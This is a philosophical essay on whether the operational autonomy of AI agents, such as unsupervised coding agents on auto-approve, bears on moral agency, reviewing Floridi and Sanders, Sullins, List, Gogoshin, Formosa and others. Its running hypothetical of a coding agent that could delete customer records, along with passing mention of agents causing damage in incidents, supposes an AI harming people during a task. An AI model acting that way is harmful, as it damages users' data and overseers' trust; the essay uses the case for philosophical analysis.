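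In the invoice example, the agent undoes a change that made things worse and tries another. It has changed its method, but "worse" still means more failing tests and a program that does not do what the developer asked. If the agent ran for a week, it could try many more methods but would have no more power over this standard than in the first minute. The nurse and the script show only that operational autonomy and moral agency do not always occur together. Kahl's view, if it is right, also explains why more unsupervised time does not bring moral agency.

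Kahl also theorises that agency originates as the response to "continuity pressure", an agent's need to remain a single evaluator across possible futures that exclude one another. Planning and optimisation depend on already having a unified evaluator, so they cannot create one. In an earlier version of the article, Kahl adds that systems which people can reset or substitute also lack authorship of their standards. Many coding agents fit that description, since a user can discard one session and start another with the same model.

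Of these conditions, the ability to revise one's standards seems the easiest to defend. Nobody writes all of their own standards, so getting standards from outside cannot by itself disqualify machines, although training may differ from upbringing in ways that matter. The condition about resetting is also doubtful. If doctors could erase a woman's memory of the past week, her actions that week would still have been her own. Ordinary people can, however, revise their standards, as the mercenary in Hakli and Mäkelä's story does when he becomes a peace activist. Kahl holds that current architectures do not let a system take part in shaping its standards, but future ones could, even if users supervised systems as closely as they do now.

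*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also distinguishes operational self-sufficiency from autonomy, but it defines autonomy differently. Under its definition, an agent is autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, regardless of where its goals came from. If one agent built another, gave it all its goals and kept no authority over it, the new agent would be autonomous from its first step. Kahl would presumably say that the new agent still had not authored its standards. The unattended coding agent is not autonomous by the paper's definition either, because the developer can come back and stop it.

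Removing that authority would not obviously make it a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, code that copies itself, which spread much faster than expected. Losing control of something is not quite the same as giving up authority over it, but the case is close enough to be instructive. It raised the question of whether the programmer had been negligent, but not whether the worm had.

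### The route through consciousness

Kenneth Himma's 2009 account of moral agency supports the same conclusion for a different reason. On the standard view, as Himma set it out, moral agency requires free deliberation and moral understanding, and both depend on consciousness. Operating unsupervised doesn't require consciousness, since a thermostat can do it. An AI agent could therefore work alone indefinitely and still lack the consciousness that moral agency requires.

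According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Véliz calls computers "moral zombies" because they may act like moral agents but are not sentient. Sparrow and Asaro argue that it makes no sense to hold a computer system responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

The argument from consciousness is independent of the others. A philosopher could think that a machine might one day author its own standards and still deny it moral agency because it isn't conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness unnecessary can still accept the separation argument about the nurse and the script. If an AI agent turned out to be conscious, Himma's condition would no longer count against it, whether its user approved every command or none of them. Some philosophers deny that moral agency requires consciousness at all, and their accounts of minimal moral agency start from that denial.

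### Whether "category mistake" is the right charge

Medsker and Virmani (2026) state the difference most strongly in *The accountability vacuum*. They hold that the engineering and Kantian uses of "autonomous" are "incompatible in kind" and that confusing them is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. They explain this as attributing a property to something that cannot have it, as in asking whether one number is heavier than another.

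Their concern is largely practical. When an agent causes damage, as in the incidents they discuss, a company can attribute the damage to "autonomous behaviour" and leave the matter there. The phrase sounds like an explanation, and it draws attention away from the people who set the agent's permissions, trained it and authorised its use. *Agents Without Agency* similarly describes a potential incentive to convince the public that AI models are "agentic", since this can deflect blame from companies.

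These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but they do not show that the two properties exclude each other. The fact that people are responsible also does not show that an agent is not. If a firm knowingly hires a reckless driver who then causes a crash, the firm and the driver may both be to blame.

One person can be autonomous in both senses. A district nurse who visits patients on her own works unsupervised, and she may also govern herself by principles she holds as her own. So the usual error is better described as equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning during an argument, than as a category mistake such as calling a number heavy. Someone reasons that an agent is autonomous, that autonomous beings are responsible for what they do, and that the agent is therefore responsible. The argument is invalid because "autonomous" means unsupervised in the first premise and self-governing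 in the second, though its conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

Medsker and Virmani might answer that the mistake lies in attributing self-governance to a machine, however one arrives at the idea. By their own definition, though, this would be a category mistake only if machines were incapable of self-governance, and they assert only that no current AI system has it. No newborn can do algebra, but a person who thought one could would be making an ordinary factual error. Calling the attribution a category mistake assumes that machines as such are incapable of self-governance. To show that, Medsker and Virmani would need an argument like Johnson's from free will, or one like Himma's together with a proof that machines cannot be conscious.

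Operational autonomy and self-governance do differ in kind in a milder sense. Operational autonomy is a relation between an agent and its overseers, while self-governance is a relation between an agent and its own motives. Living alone and being lonely differ in much the same way, since one is about a household and the other is about how someone feels, and either can occur without the other.

People who want to build moral machines can accept a difference of this sort. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes functional criteria for artificial moral agents based on large language models. One is "functional autonomy", the practical ability to perform complex moral tasks and adapt to new situations without constant human oversight. The paper denies that these systems have Kantian autonomy, and it draws the distinction partly to avoid "mistaking action for agency".

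### Separate properties can still be correlated

The examples of the nurse and the script show that operational autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral agency, but they leave open whether it is evidence of moral agency. Similarly, living alone may be a sign of loneliness even though neither implies the other. A few people who live alone and aren't lonely would not settle the question. A researcher would have to compare how common loneliness is among people who live alone and people who live with others.

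Both *M* and *O* depend on the agent's capacities *c*, so a high *O* might be evidence about *c*, and through it about *M*. How strong that evidence is depends on what raised *O*. When a user switches on auto-approve, the whole rise comes from *p*, and an observer who knows this learns nothing about the agent. If a new agent completes much harder work than last year's with the same permissions and no more help, its capacities have probably improved, though perhaps not the ones that matter for morality. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so in practice many of these evaluations may heavily reflect *c*.

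If researchers could determine *c* directly, the autonomy score would add nothing:

*P*(*M* | *c*, *O*) = *P*(*M* | *c*)

To that extent, the separation view is right that operational autonomy does not *in itself* bear on moral agency. But nobody can yet tell by examining a model whether it has the capacities that moral agency requires, so indirect evidence may be useful for now.

This will not persuade someone who is certain that no machine can be a moral agent. If they give *M* a probability of zero before they read the log, nothing in the log can raise it. But that certainty has to come from a view about free will or consciousness, and the cases of auto-approve, the nurse and the script do not provide it.

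Someone who defends Himma's condition less absolutely would ask whether unsupervised work makes consciousness more likely. Running unattended is poor evidence on its own, since digestion works reliably for a lifetime without conscious direction. Finding a way around a problem that nobody foresaw might be better evidence, but that evidence would come from what the agent did. The supervisor's absence matters mainly because it rules out the supervisor as the source of the solution.

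## The view that functional independence can support minimal moral agency

Some philosophers think the standard view requires things that nobody checks before treating a person as a moral agent. We watch what a new colleague does, expect her to keep certain rules and react when she breaks them, without first establishing that she has free will or an inner life. If that is enough for people, it could be enough for a machine. On this view, a machine that acts independently and can do good or harm might be a minimal moral agent, meaning it meets a reduced set of conditions that usually leaves out consciousness and full responsibility.

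Another argument for this view is practical. Large teams write software, other people test and configure it, and it may then learn things that none of them put there. When such software does harm, there may be no individual at fault. Philosophers have argued about free will for centuries without settling it, and a concept of moral agency that depends on the answer will be of little use until they do.

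### Agents at a level of description

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) gave this view its best-known form, which they call "mind-less morality". They hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction used to describe it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, the features an observer chooses to record. A car's owner might record its security and where she keeps it, while a mechanic might record the state of its engine. Both descriptions can be correct, but they are useful for answering different questions.

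At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three properties. In slightly simplified notation, suppose that a system in state *s* receives input *x* and moves to a new state *δ*(*s*, *x*), where *δ* is the rule it follows.

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment act on each other, so some inputs change *s*.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without a stimulus, so *δ*(*s*, no input) sometimes differs from *s*.
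- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rule *δ* itself.

An agent is a *moral* agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Suppose a hospital's security camera records two carers, H and W. Both respond to the patient, make decisions that are not just reactions to an immediate stimulus, and revise their methods as treatments succeed or fail. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the recording does not show which is which. Anyone who would call the human a moral agent on this evidence should say the same of the machine.

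Once something counts as a moral agent, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to decide whether it is good or evil. A function *f* combines the observables into a number, and the agent is good if *f* never exceeds a tolerance *τ*. For a device that heats a hospital ward, *f* could be the difference between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages misfiled. The device does not need a concept of well-being, because people make the ethical judgement when they choose *τ*.

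In Floridi and Sanders's sense, an agent is autonomous if it can change its own state without a stimulus, whether or not a user supervises it. An ordinary thermostat has a great deal of operational autonomy, but it switches only when the temperature changes, so it is not autonomous in this sense at a level of abstraction that records temperature as an input. A coding agent that needs approval for every command has little operational autonomy, but it may reason through several steps between approvals. At a level of abstraction that records those steps, it changes its own state without a stimulus. Switching on auto-approve would raise its autonomy level on the L1 to L5 scale but would not affect whether it is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

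The agent in the invoice example is interactive, since it reads files and changes them. It is autonomous in the way just described, and it could do harm by deleting the customer records. It is less clear whether the agent is adaptable. To its user, it seems to learn during the hour, because it drops a repair that failed and tries another. But the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and only the text it has accumulated about the task changes. An observer who counts that text as part of the agent's state will find that the agent followed the same rule throughout and did not adapt. Whether a coding agent qualifies as a moral agent on this view therefore depends on the level of description used to judge its adaptability.

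### Whether the observer decides

This dependence on the observer looks like a weakness, as one of the standard illustrations of the method shows. In 1961 Donald Michie described Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. To make Menace's move, someone draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace made. After a draw, the operator returns each of those beads with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. With these adjustments, Menace eventually stops losing.

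An observer watching a single game sees a system that is interactive and autonomous but does not adapt. Over a whole tournament, the observer sees it improve, so at that level it is an agent. If the observer opens the boxes and sees the fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, the system no longer counts as an agent at that level.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this sort of difference against Floridi and Sanders. It contrasts the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's, and argues that if a table the agent cannot modify controls its behaviour, the designer can distinguish it from a human being. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also objects to the method, on the grounds that it makes moral agents, in essence, systems that someone views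 at a particular level of abstraction.

Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels of abstraction are better than others, because we can compare how informative they are and how well they explain the data. They also point out that human beings stop looking like agents at the level of cells and chemical signals, where nobody is making a decision. So the fact that Menace stops looking like an agent when we open the boxes does not by itself show that it never was one.

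The second reply works well against the assumption that the designer's view must always take priority, but it is less convincing as a defence of Menace. The tournament spectator sees an agent only because she cannot see the beads. Once she can, she has a simpler explanation of everything Menace does, whereas opening a person's skull does not give us a simpler explanation of how she votes. A satisfactory account would need to explain why one level is the right one for deciding about agency. *Interrogating artificial agency* moves in this direction by requiring evidence from a system's architecture as well as its behaviour, so an observer cannot ignore how the system works inside.

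### Accountable but not to blame

Even at a well-chosen level, many things meet these criteria. An email filter that learns its user's preferences can count as a moral agent, and as an evil one if it loses too many messages. Floridi and Sanders accept such results, and make them easier to accept by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of it. It is also responsible, and so open to praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states, and Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to scold an app.

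On this account, agents can be morally evaluated even when it would be wrong to put them on trial. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, so he is not to blame, yet he was the source of both evils. A search-and-rescue dog saves people's lives, though to the dog this is a game. Parents correct the behaviour of children who are too young to blame.

If the coding agent had deleted the customer records, Floridi and Sanders could call it accountable without asking what it intended. The company could then modify it, disconnect it or, in the extreme case, delete it without a backup. Nobody would first have to identify one guilty engineer. The company might also be at fault.

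Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, extended the idea to language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. Floridi argued that these systems do not think, reason or understand, but that they are a new form of agency because they act successfully and improve with feedback. Some of the errors Floridi cites, such as a wrong answer about the only daughter of Laura's mother, are little guide to the models of late 2026, but the position doesn't depend on them. Someone can be thoroughly sceptical about machine minds and still count machines as moral agents.

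But this may be moral agency in name only. A river that floods a village is also a source of harm, and the villagers respond by raising its banks. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a river, unlike their agents, does not adapt. Adaptability makes a system easier to correct, but it is hard to see how it could put the system under an obligation. Brey (2014) suggests calling artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of a network that have moral implications. With that label, the company could still do everything it could do before, without implying that its email filter has duties.

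Defenders of this view reply that critics who insist on blame reduce morality to one part of it. The example of the parents gives this reply some support. But parents correct small children partly because the children will later understand the correction, and nobody expects a filter to do so. If moral agency is the capacity to let moral requirements guide one's conduct, as most philosophers use the term, the filter lacks it, because the moral requirement exists only in the minds of the people who set its tolerance. Floridi and Sanders show that a system can be a source of moral harm without having a mind. Most of their opponents could accept this and still ask what else moral agency requires.

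### Sullins's three questions

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on their account but sets stricter requirements. Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if it is significantly autonomous from its programmers, operators and users, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

Sullins uses "autonomous" in the engineering sense, meaning that no other agent or user directly controls the machine. Remotely controlled robots, among which Sullins counts NASA's Mars rovers, don't meet this condition because human operators make the major decisions and supply the moral reasoning. On this view, moral agency requires something close to operational autonomy, though not a high degree of it. The robot must make at least some of the major decisions about its actions using its own programming. A coding agent that works out a repair and then waits for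 approval has done that, but one that types whatever its user dictates has not.

Sullins requires that a robot not behave even "temporarily" as a remotely controlled one. This has the awkward implication that a robot could lose its moral agency for ten minutes and then regain it, although a nurse keeps hers even under close supervision. Sullins might reply that moral agency lies partly in the relations between people and machines, which change when an operator takes over.

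Sullins does not consider autonomy sufficient for moral agency, since bacteria and computer viruses have it too. The robot's behaviour must also be so complex that we have to explain it by a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Sullins requires only apparent intention, because nobody can prove that human beings have real intentions either. A systematic test would make this condition depend less on an observer's impressions. Ward (2024) takes a step towards one with a formal definition of intention in causal models, which researchers can use to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour.

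The last condition is that we can make sense of the robot's behaviour only by assuming it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins gives the example of a robot nurse whose conduct makes sense only if we ascribe to it the "belief" that it has a duty to care for its patients. Again, the belief can be merely apparent, as long as it functions as a belief when the robot deals with moral problems.

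The coding agent's case depends on this condition. Nobody directly controlled the agent during its hour alone, and repairing the fault another way while leaving the customer records in place looks deliberate. But if it was only following an instruction about that folder, we do not need a sense of duty toward the customers to explain what it did. An apparent duty would begin to explain the agent's behavior only if it protected the folder, and other people's data elsewhere, without any such instruction.

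Sullins thought that such a robot nurse was not yet available, and that no robot of the near future would be as cognitively robust as a guide dog. Today's agents exceed that expectation in several respects, because they can plan long repairs and explain them in prose, although a dog probably still has the better claim to an inner life. Sullins uses guide dogs to show that praise can be shared, since people admire both the trainer and the dog. Machines that fall short of full moral agency are better compared to a guard dog, where most of the praise or blame goes to whoever decided to own it and put it to work.

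Selmer Bringsjord denies that any robot could be a moral agent, using a laboratory robot called PERI as his example. PERI can hold a globe, which stands for doing right, or drop it, which stands for doing wrong. Its program determines which it does, or chance does if the programmers add a random element, and PERI does not choose freely in either case. Sullins answers that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices too, so by this standard people would not be moral agents either. This answer is sound, but it leaves open whether programming or training can give a machine values of its own.

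### Free will as a matter of explanation

Floridi and Sanders put free will aside, and Sullins calls it a red herring. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, instead argues that some AI agents already have it, in a functional sense. The argument draws on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of explaining what something does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, develops this into a theory on which anything with free will meets three conditions:

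- *Intentional agency*: it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

Alternative possibilities seem to be out of reach for a computer that runs deterministic software. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let *F* be the rule that takes each detailed state *s* of the computer to exactly one next state, and let *σ*(*s*) be a coarser description of the same state in terms of beliefs and goals. Many detailed states can share one coarse description *q*. The possibilities that are open at the coarse level are then

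{ *σ*(*F*(*s*)) : *σ*(*s*) = *q* }

and this set can have several members, even though *F* never leaves any single *s* with more than one successor. The same may be true of a tumbling die, so this condition does little without the other two.

An intention causally controls an action when two counterfactuals are true. Suppose I raise my arm to vote yes in a committee. My intention to vote yes controls that movement if I would not have raised my arm without the intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. A researcher could apply this to a coding agent by varying its apparent goal of preserving data and checking whether customer records survive.

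List argues that a system has free will only if we cannot adequately explain it without treating it as an agent that makes choices. This excludes thermostats and chess computers. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, or that a chess computer chooses the move it thinks best, but we can explain both just as well mechanically. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* similarly contrasts hammers, which we understand no better by attributing beliefs to them, with language models, whose output we can hardly predict any better by knowing about graphics cards and network layers.

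This also improves on Floridi and Sanders's treatment of levels, because the right level is now the one that explains best, whichever level an observer chooses. In a March 2025 revision, List relaxed the requirement from indispensability to "good explanatory reasons". He also suggests there that a good explanation is a sign of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. A critic could still ask whether we need talk of goals only because we understand the mechanism poorly. List would presumably answer that neuroscience has not made talk of people's goals redundant and probably never will.

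Martela applies the three conditions to two agents built on large language models. Voyager plays Minecraft, an open-ended computer game. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes how it experiments and gradually refines a library of skills. "Spitenik" is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. Martela finds that both meet all three conditions, and that we have to assume they have free will to understand and predict them. The drone shows only what the theory implies about such a machine. Voyager is better evidence because it exists, although it sets its own goals only within a game that people chose for it.

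The implications for moral responsibility are much more modest. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela calls free will a key condition for responsibility but not a sufficient one, and adds that AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one into it. List agrees that free will is not enough, because responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity for moral cognition. Other animals arguably lack this capacity even though they may have free will. Voyager could therefore pass Martela's test without having any idea of right and wrong. List explicitly separates functional autonomy from responsibility, although *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* accuses him of conflating them. The accusation better fits Aalto's announcement, which suggests that responsibility "may move" from the developer to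 the agent.

A coding agent probably has free will in this sense, and the deciding condition is intentional agency. "It thought the date format was wrong, changed it, saw more tests fail and changed it back" explains part of the agent's hour far better than a record of several trillion multiplications. List holds that explaining the agent this way already assumes that it had options. Whether the developer was watching during that hour would make no difference. List replies to the objection that AI systems act only when someone prompts them by saying that they may have free will in phases, like an animal that hibernates for part of the year.

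### Keeping the rules

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, goes further than any of these authors and argues that a robot could be morally responsible without being self-governing. The argument starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that responsible agents are the fitting targets of practices such as resentment, gratitude, blame and praise. Gogoshin concludes that these practices are actually responses to reliable behaviour.

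Gogoshin argues that if a robot keeps the moral rules of its role as reliably as people we treat as responsible, we have no good ground for refusing to treat it as responsible too. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a bar to watch the end of a match, and his friend resents it. The resentment hurts, which gives the man a reason to keep his promises in future, but he should have kept this one whether or not anyone minded. In Gogoshin's view, people condition one another in this way from childhood, and many adults may keep moral rules mainly to avoid disapproval. Kant would call that heteronomy, but we still treat these adults as responsible. Gogoshin grants that the robot would not be morally autonomous, because it could not give itself the moral law.

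Gogoshin argues that an agent can be responsible even when actively blaming it would be inappropriate, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Angela Smith. Gogoshin is replying to the objection that it is strange to call something responsible if we would never blame it. We might, for instance, decide not to reproach a friend who has plainly done wrong. But we hold back with the friend because of the circumstances, whereas there may never be any point in blaming a robot, since it cannot feel guilt or take blame to heart. Gogoshin acknowledges that robots lack these capacities and that blaming them could lead to scapegoating.

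The claim about our practices is also too strong. We can judge motives only from behaviour, but that doesn't mean we care only about behaviour. A doctor who diagnoses an infection from a fever is still interested in the infection. As Gogoshin notes, people look harder at motives when something has gone wrong, and a nurse who gives a fatal dose by mistake gets a very different response from one who meant to kill. Motives also help us predict future conduct, as in Kant's example of the person who is honest only for a good reputation.

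Gogoshin's test depends on reliability, and one good hour with the customer records would be very weak evidence that a coding agent is reliable. The agent would need a long record of respecting other people's data, including in situations its instructions did not cover. Sessions in which a user approves each command can supply part of this record, but if she rejects the harmful ones, she deserves some of the credit for the agent's good conduct. Unsupervised sessions are therefore a better test of whether the agent keeps the rules by itself.

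## The view that operational autonomy counts in part

Unsupervised work might bear on moral agency in either of two ways without being enough for it. On the spectrum view, running without an operator is at the low end of a scale with self-governance at the top, so an agent that runs alone is already part of the way there. On the evidential view, the two are different properties, but long unsupervised work is a sign of the capacities that self-governance needs. Similarly, a child who is four feet tall is part of the way to being six feet tall, and the child's height is also a sign that the child is about seven, although height is no part of age. Someone could accept either view and reject the other.

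### One scale for machines and people

Formosa and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum. The bottom is basic machine autonomy, which, in their examples, a self-driving vehicle has and a remote-controlled car lacks. The top is the full autonomous agency of some mature adults. They place current AI systems nearer the bottom, no matter how sophisticated their independent operation is.

Formosa (2021) argues in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* that a machine is more autonomous when it responds to a wider range of inputs and can act, reason and choose in a wider range of conditions without real-time human input. This is a better measure than time alone, because it makes a coding agent that copes with missing files and broken tests more autonomous than a script that checks a server every five minutes for a year.

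Formosa also thinks that people and machines both gain autonomy by taking on significant choices and lose it by handing them over. Excessive oversight reduces human autonomy too. An architect whose client redraws every line has less control over her work than one whose client looks only at the finished plans. This is the best argument for a single scale, because it shows that freedom from supervision contributes something to people's autonomy.

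To reach the top of the scale, an agent has to meet three requirements that Formosa and colleagues draw from theories of personal autonomy.

- *Self-directed goal setting*: the agent can generate, modify and prioritise its own goals. Having preferences is not enough, and neither is pursuing an objective that someone else programmed.
- *Genuine choice*: the agent has an adequate range of valuable options and chooses among them in the light of values it has examined and accepted. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can decide only such things as whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He makes choices, but they are too meagre for him to direct his life.
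- *Critical reflection*: the agent can examine its guiding values, endorse them or revise them. Formosa and colleagues think this takes a degree of self-consciousness, meaning awareness of oneself as a distinct agent.

They find that current systems fall short on all three. A system may adjust its behaviour after feedback, but it cannot revise its basic values, which came from training. It also lacks attitudes such as self-respect, which they count among the skills of autonomy, even if a language model can write "I respect myself".

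### Whether more time alone moves an agent up the scale

More unsupervised time does not make an agent more autonomous in goal setting or critical reflection, for the reason Kahl gives about standards. A coding agent left alone for a week would set itself many more small goals, but all of them would still serve the repair.

Genuine choice is a harder case because it depends partly on circumstances. If someone pulls Raz's man out of the pit, he becomes more autonomous without any change in his mind. But having options is different from being unsupervised. Nobody watches over the man in the pit, and that does not make him more autonomous. Auto-approve does give a coding agent more options, since it can now carry out steps that it could previously only propose. However, a wide range of options helps only a being that can weigh them by its own values, so auto-approve would add little to an agent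 that fails the other two requirements.

So something else has to change for an agent to move up the scale, and that could happen while a user approved every command. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe the relation more accurately. Beings that can govern themselves can also regulate themselves, but many self-regulating systems cannot govern themselves. A single-celled organism regulates itself, yet its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on the kind of organism it is, not on anything it has learned. It could regulate itself indefinitely without becoming more self-governing.

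*Autonomous AI*, a paper on legal rights for AI systems, rejects the single scale and proposes two separate concepts, person autonomy and machine autonomy. Thermostats, cars and people belong on one scale only if the same quantity increases along it. The quantity near the bottom of Formosa's spectrum is the range of conditions a machine can handle without help, but near the top it is mostly the ability to reflect on one's goals and values. The nurse who needs a countersignature for everything could rank low on the first and high on the second, so the spectrum is more useful as a list of milestones than as a measure.

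*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a May 2026 symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed milestones of this sort. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to revise beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Sebo connected responsibility more closely with intentional and rational agency than with minimal agency. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, since biology and upbringing shape people too.

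### Separate scales for autonomy and goals

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also use grades, but on four separate scales, each running from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, a system can do only what its principal (the person or system directing it) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight or control. Lassiter and Bent note that no fully autonomous AI agent is in operation yet.

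The other scales cover efficacy, which is how far an agent can affect an environment and how much that environment matters, generality across tasks, and goal complexity. Only at the top of the goal complexity scale, GC.5, does an agent generate its own goal structures without limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
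| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are old by now, but the grades still make trouble for a single spectrum. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 and less complex goals. It has the same autonomy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it pursues only one goal, winning, and cannot form any outside the game. If freedom from oversight and the handling of goals belonged to one scale, the two columns would put the systems in the same order. (The grades are the authors' judgements, so what they establish is that the two ideas can come apart.)

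Even an agent at GC.5 might not govern itself. It could keep inventing goals without caring which of them moved it to act, much like Frankfurt's wanton. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an example of what would be missing, in which a person notices that she eats when she is anxious, decides that anxiety should not drive her eating, and adopts a policy for dinner. None of their levels requires anything like this, because they wanted a framework for governance that did not depend on human-like mental states.

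*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes self-sufficiency from self-directedness, but counts both freedom from outside control and generating one's own goals as self-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate these two in their scales.

### How far agents have moved since early 2025

Some of what Formosa and colleagues wrote about AI in early 2025 is out of date. They described large language models as "fundamentally reactive", dependent on static data and unable to learn from real-time experience, and they said AI systems in general were confined to pre-programmed objectives. The abstract of the published version, *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2026), still contains the claim about pre-programmed objectives.

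The description was open to challenge even when they wrote it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) had already pointed to agents that generate their own subgoals and devise plans for open-ended objectives. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that the view that algorithmic systems produce only what people build or feed into them is increasingly out of date. They write that most modern agents have components for memory, planning, tool use and continual adaptation.

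The charge that agents are reactive has also been tested almost directly. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task and told them in the prompt that they could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles, and its closing note from one cycle was fed into the next. It also had a memory and could message an operator, who replied only when asked. Szeider ran six models three times each.

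In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, started with ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" marks paths to avoid. It then wrote a simulation and, because it could not run code, found four bugs by working through the program step by step. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One of these agents wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the agents philosophised about their own nature.

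Nobody gave the o3 agent the goal of inventing a negative pheromone, so "pre-programmed objectives" is a poor description of what it did. It is less clear that the agent set its goals in the sense that self-governance requires. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' architecture. All three runs of o3 produced projects and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, so the type of activity seems to have depended on the model. Szeider had also set the models to vary their output very little, which would make runs of the same model more alike. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so the agent was partly following instructions when it explored.

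Agents have therefore gained autonomy in setting goals since early 2025, but this seems to be due to memory, tools and training rather than the absence of a supervisor. Two of the older criticisms still apply. The first is that people still set most of the goals, while agents choose the subgoals and plans, according to Chai and Railton. The second is that forming a new project is not the same as revising the values used to judge projects.

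### Learning to manage alone

Chai and Railton give autonomy a different role. They list seven capacities that make up agency. Six are representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning while monitoring oneself, and learning. The seventh, autonomy, is exercising the other six more or less without outside control. So how impressive an agent's autonomy is depends on what it does on its own. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy, but it does little planning, supervised or not.

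They also argue that independence helps an agent to develop. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, improved as its developers removed human input. At three or four, children begin to resist adult requests that they see as harmful or unfair. As they grow, they spend more time unsupervised, and they can be safe then only if they learn to regulate themselves. On this account, people become more responsible agents by exercising greater autonomy.

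This claim is about causes, unlike the claim that unsupervised work is evidence of moral agency. Parents may let a teenager travel alone because it will make her more responsible, even if they learn almost nothing from her safe return about how responsible she already is. If Chai and Railton are right, supervision could affect whether machines ever become moral agents, but mainly during training. An hour of unsupervised work does not make a coding agent more mature if its weights stay fixed, although the agent may save notes for later and its developers may train a future model on the record.

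It is also uncertain how well AlphaZero's example applies to moral development, because AlphaZero became much better at winning but never evaluated that goal. Chai and Railton do not expect independence alone to produce good values. They point out that children have evolved social dispositions that AI agents lack, and they want developers to attend to the "upbringing" of agents as carefully as people attend to children's.

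### How much an unsupervised hour proves

The evidential argument is that we should think an agent somewhat likelier to be self-governing if it can work for hours without help, because such work requires abilities that self-governance also requires. An agent that repairs a program alone, for example, has to plan, notice its own mistakes and keep to its purpose when something unexpected happens. Chai and Railton do not make this argument. List comes closer by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, but supervised behaviour can also provide those reasons.

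An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument is. Let *S* mean that an agent is self-governing and *E* that it succeeds at a long task unsupervised. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of *S* once we have seen *E*:

*P*(*S* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *S*) *P*(*S*) / [*P*(*E* | *S*) *P*(*S*) + *P*(*E* | not *S*) *P*(not *S*)]

Suppose that we begin by giving *S* a probability of 10%. We expect a self-governing agent to succeed 90% of the time, and an agent without self-governance to succeed 85% of the time, because good planning and a clear instruction are usually enough. Then

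*P*(*S* | *E*) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would be self-governing, and 90 of those would succeed. Of the other 900, 765 would also succeed. An agent's success therefore raises the probability that it is self-governing from 10% to only about 10.5%.

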